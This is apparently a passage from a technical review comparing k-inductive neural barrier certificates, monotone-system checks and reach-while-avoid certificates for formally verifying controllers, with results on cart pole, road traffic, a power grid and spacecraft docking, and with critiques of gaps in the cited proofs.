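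The team trained each certificate, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, on sampled states. If validation found violations, they added these to the training data and retrained the network. They assumed that the dynamics are known, that the system never leaves a bounded state space, and that there is a limit on how quickly the policy's output and the next state can change with the current state.

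| Task | Proved with k = 1 | Proved with k = 2 only | Not proved (failures in simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.03 (207) |
| Pendulum | r = 0 | None | r = 0.01 (675), r = 0.03 (720) |
| Tora | r = 0 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.04 (1,113) |
| B1 | r = 0, r = 0.1 | None | r = 0.2 (43) |

In all five unproved cases, simulated runs reached bad states, so no certificate exists. The method therefore found a proof wherever one was possible, and in two of seven cases it needed k = 2. An ordinary certificate must also exist in those two cases, but training did not find one in time. A larger network or more time might have been enough.

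The conditions in the experiments are stricter than the ones above. The ordinary condition is B(x₁) ≤ (1 − λ)B(x₀) for a constant λ between 0 and 1, with the threshold at zero. For k = 2, Zhi and colleagues replace the implication with

$$B(x_2)\;\le\;\tau_0\,B(x_0)+\tau_1\,B(x_1),\qquad \tau_0,\tau_1\ge 0.$$

If B is at most zero at x₀ and x₁, then so is the right-hand side, and therefore B(x₂). This condition is easier to check than an implication, but it rejects some valid certificates. In the example above, B = y − 1 passes with τ₀ = ½ and τ₁ = 0.

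When the noise makes complete safety impossible, a different kind of certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. With k = 1, the bound is 1 − B(x₀). With k = 2, it is 1 − 2B(x₀) − c, where c is the amount by which B may rise on average in one step. If B(x₀) is 0.05 and c is 0.01, the bound is 95% with k = 1 and 89% with k = 2. But finding the certificates for all four tasks took 23% less time in total with k = 2, about 66 minutes instead of 85.

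The team reports a similar saving for upper bounds, but the printed conditions for them contradict each other. They require B to be lower in bad states than in initial ones, but also to grow on average until the system reaches a bad state. Two of the inequalities are probably reversed.

### Unknown coefficients

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the dynamics are fully known. Their three test systems have two state variables each, and none contains a neural policy. (The pendulum has a simple hand-written controller.)

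The user supplies a list of terms that may occur in the equations, such as $x_1$, $e^{-x_1}$ and $\sin^2 x_1$, but not their coefficients. The method then recovers the dynamics from a single run. With six terms, seven consecutive states are enough, because they give six equations for the six unknown coefficients of each variable. This works only if the list contains every term that matters and the measurements have no noise. Under these assumptions the model is exact, so only the coefficients of the "unknown" dynamics have to be found from data.

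Their conditions go back to a 2021 paper by Mahathi Anand and colleagues and put a limit on how far B may rise:

- B ≤ 0 in initial states, and B > (k − 1)ε in bad states;
- B rises by at most ε in one step, as long as it is at most (k − 1)ε;
- if B ≤ 0, then B is no higher k steps later than it is now.

For example, with k = 3 and ε = 0.1, B could take the values −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and −0.06. It can rise above zero for two steps, but never above 0.2, and after three steps it is at or below its starting value.

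Wooding and colleagues found certificates with k = 2 for two systems and k = 3 for the third. For the system with the most complicated equations, a network with only four hidden neurons was enough after one round of retraining. None of the three certificates met the ordinary conditions, but the team tested only functions trained for a larger k, so this does not show that ordinary certificates would have been hard to find. They write that k-inductive certificates generally took fewer rounds of training, but they give no figures.

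The proof for that system also has a gap. The solver checks B only for $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −2 and 2, and the paper assumes that the system never leaves this square. With the published equations, however, a run from (0.5, −2) leaves it after about 30 steps. That run cannot come back, because both variables keep growing, but the certificate does not rule out another run leaving the square and returning to a bad state.

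### Thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues handle far larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable later on. A simple road network is an example, because adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later. The bad states must also be such that if one state is bad, so is every state with equal or higher values.

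For such systems, the team proves that a safe system always has a certificate that is itself monotone, so a whole box of states can be checked by simulating its lowest and highest corners. The check requires that if B stays at or below δ for k states of the run from the lowest corner, it is also at or below δ after k steps from the highest corner. All other states in the box lie between these corners, so they also satisfy the inductive step. The simulator can be a black box, and no solver is necessary.

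A road with two segments shows how much k can matter. Each segment can hold a density of up to 50, and more than 40 counts as congestion. The team divided the states into four boxes, one of which contains all states without congestion. With k = 1, the check fails because, from a density of 40 in both segments, the published equations give about 41.7 in the first segment one step later. With k = 100, it succeeds because even this dense traffic has largely cleared after 100 steps. Training took 0.05 seconds. The team also found an ordinary certificate for this road, but only after dividing the states into 103,000 boxes.

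Large values of k are practical because each additional step adds one simulator call rather than another copy of a network to a solver query. A run with k = 50,000 on a road with 1,000 segments took about nine minutes.

The largest system is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a model of the European power grid. It took 787 seconds with k = 2 and 13,666 simulator samples. This system has a neural controller, which was trained together with the certificate and not through reinforcement learning. The road, population and ribosome models have no controller.

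All reported sample counts equal n + 3k + 1 for n state variables. They grow slowly because a state is bad if any variable exceeds its limit, so one corner per variable covers the bad states. The two other tools compared failed on a population model with three variables, but neither uses monotonicity.

The control problem is easier than one might expect from the number 13,659. In a monotone system, lower inputs always lead to equal or lower states, so if any controller keeps the system safe, a controller that always applies the lowest input does too. The method also requires the neural controller to be monotone, so it may never reduce an input because a state variable has risen. Most controllers have to make such reductions. The early-stopping policy for the water tank, for instance, adds less water as the level rises. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger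 monotone one, but their benchmarks are already monotone.

### A certificate for safety and arrival

The certificates so far prove only that nothing bad happens. For the docking spacecraft, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* uses a reach-while-avoid certificate, which also proves that the deputy arrives. It is a function V with constants α > β and ε > 0 such that:

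- V(x) ≤ β in every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal, then V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε in the next state x′.

Until the deputy reaches the goal, V falls by at least ε per step. It therefore stays below α, so the deputy never enters an unsafe state. V also never falls below γ, so the deputy must reach the goal within (β − γ)/ε steps.

This limit can be extremely loose. With the team's values of β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, a γ of −10 would give a limit of 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one second per step. In training, the team aimed for a fall of 10⁻⁴ per step and used the much smaller ε only for the proof.

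A state counts as unsafe if the deputy breaks the speed limit or moves more than a metre beyond the starting square in either direction. The speed limit contains square roots, which Marabou cannot handle exactly. Mandal and colleagues therefore approximate each speed and distance by measuring it along 400 directions and taking the largest value. The approximation is accurate to about 0.003%, and they round it so that no unsafe state counts as safe.

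The training loop starts from a policy trained with the redesigned reward and repeats these steps:

1. Train V and the policy together until no sampled state violates a condition. (At the very beginning, V trains alone for a while so that its random initial values do not disturb the policy.)
2. Use Marabou to search for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the answer is SAT, add states near the counterexample to the training data and return to step 1. If every query is UNSAT, the proof is complete.

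With a limit of 12 hours, this basic loop succeeded in one of five trials for starting positions up to 1 metre from the chief in each direction, and never for larger areas. A modified version fixed the value of V in advance, at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network had to learn only the values in between. It succeeded in all five trials at both 1 and 2 metres, in two of five at 3 metres, and in none at 4 or 5.

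To cover larger areas, the team chained several policies. The first docks from up to 3 metres away. The next starts from up to 5 metres away and only has to bring the deputy into a state where the first policy's certificate applies. The first policy then takes over. With five policies, the proof covers starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage.

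### Certificates and k-induction on the docking task

| | k-induction | Reach-while-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | One, fixed before the proof | Up to five, each retrained with its certificate |
| Copies of a policy per query | Up to 12 | 1 |
| Hidden ReLUs per query | Up to 480 | 160 for one certificate, about 280 in a chain |
| Starting states | Up to 25 m away, speeds up to 0.2 m/s in each direction | Up to 11 m away, at rest |
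| Proved | The distance falls at some point | The deputy docks and obeys the speed limit |
| Time | 3.8 hours, without time-outs | 5.7 hours, fastest trials only |

The certificate proves more than the k-induction proof, and Mandal and colleagues call it their most complete result. The k-induction proof covers only states inside a box that the deputy can leave. The certificate avoids this gap because it counts leaving the permitted area as unsafe, and so proves that the deputy never leaves that area. The certificate does not prove that the deputy stays docked after it arrives.

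The difference is probably mainly because the quantities for k-induction had to be chosen by hand. A trained V can decrease even while the deputy detours away from the chief, because its values don't have to track the distance. Training the policy at the same time helps further, because this can remove behavior that is hard to certify.

Training the policy along with the certificate also has a drawback, because the resulting proof is about a new policy. To verify an existing policy, an operator would have to keep it fixed and train only the certificate, as Zhi and colleagues did for safety. If the training loop times out, the operator learns little about the policy. The failed k-induction queries, by contrast, produced concrete runs that guided the redesign.

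The two methods could be combined. V would have to fall by ε at some point within k steps, rather than at every step, unless the deputy docks first, and it would have to stay below α until then. This would still prove both safety and arrival, and a smaller network might be able to learn such a V. But each query would contain up to k copies of the policy. The three studies of k-inductive certificates cover only safety, so they do not show whether a smaller network would make up for the larger queries.
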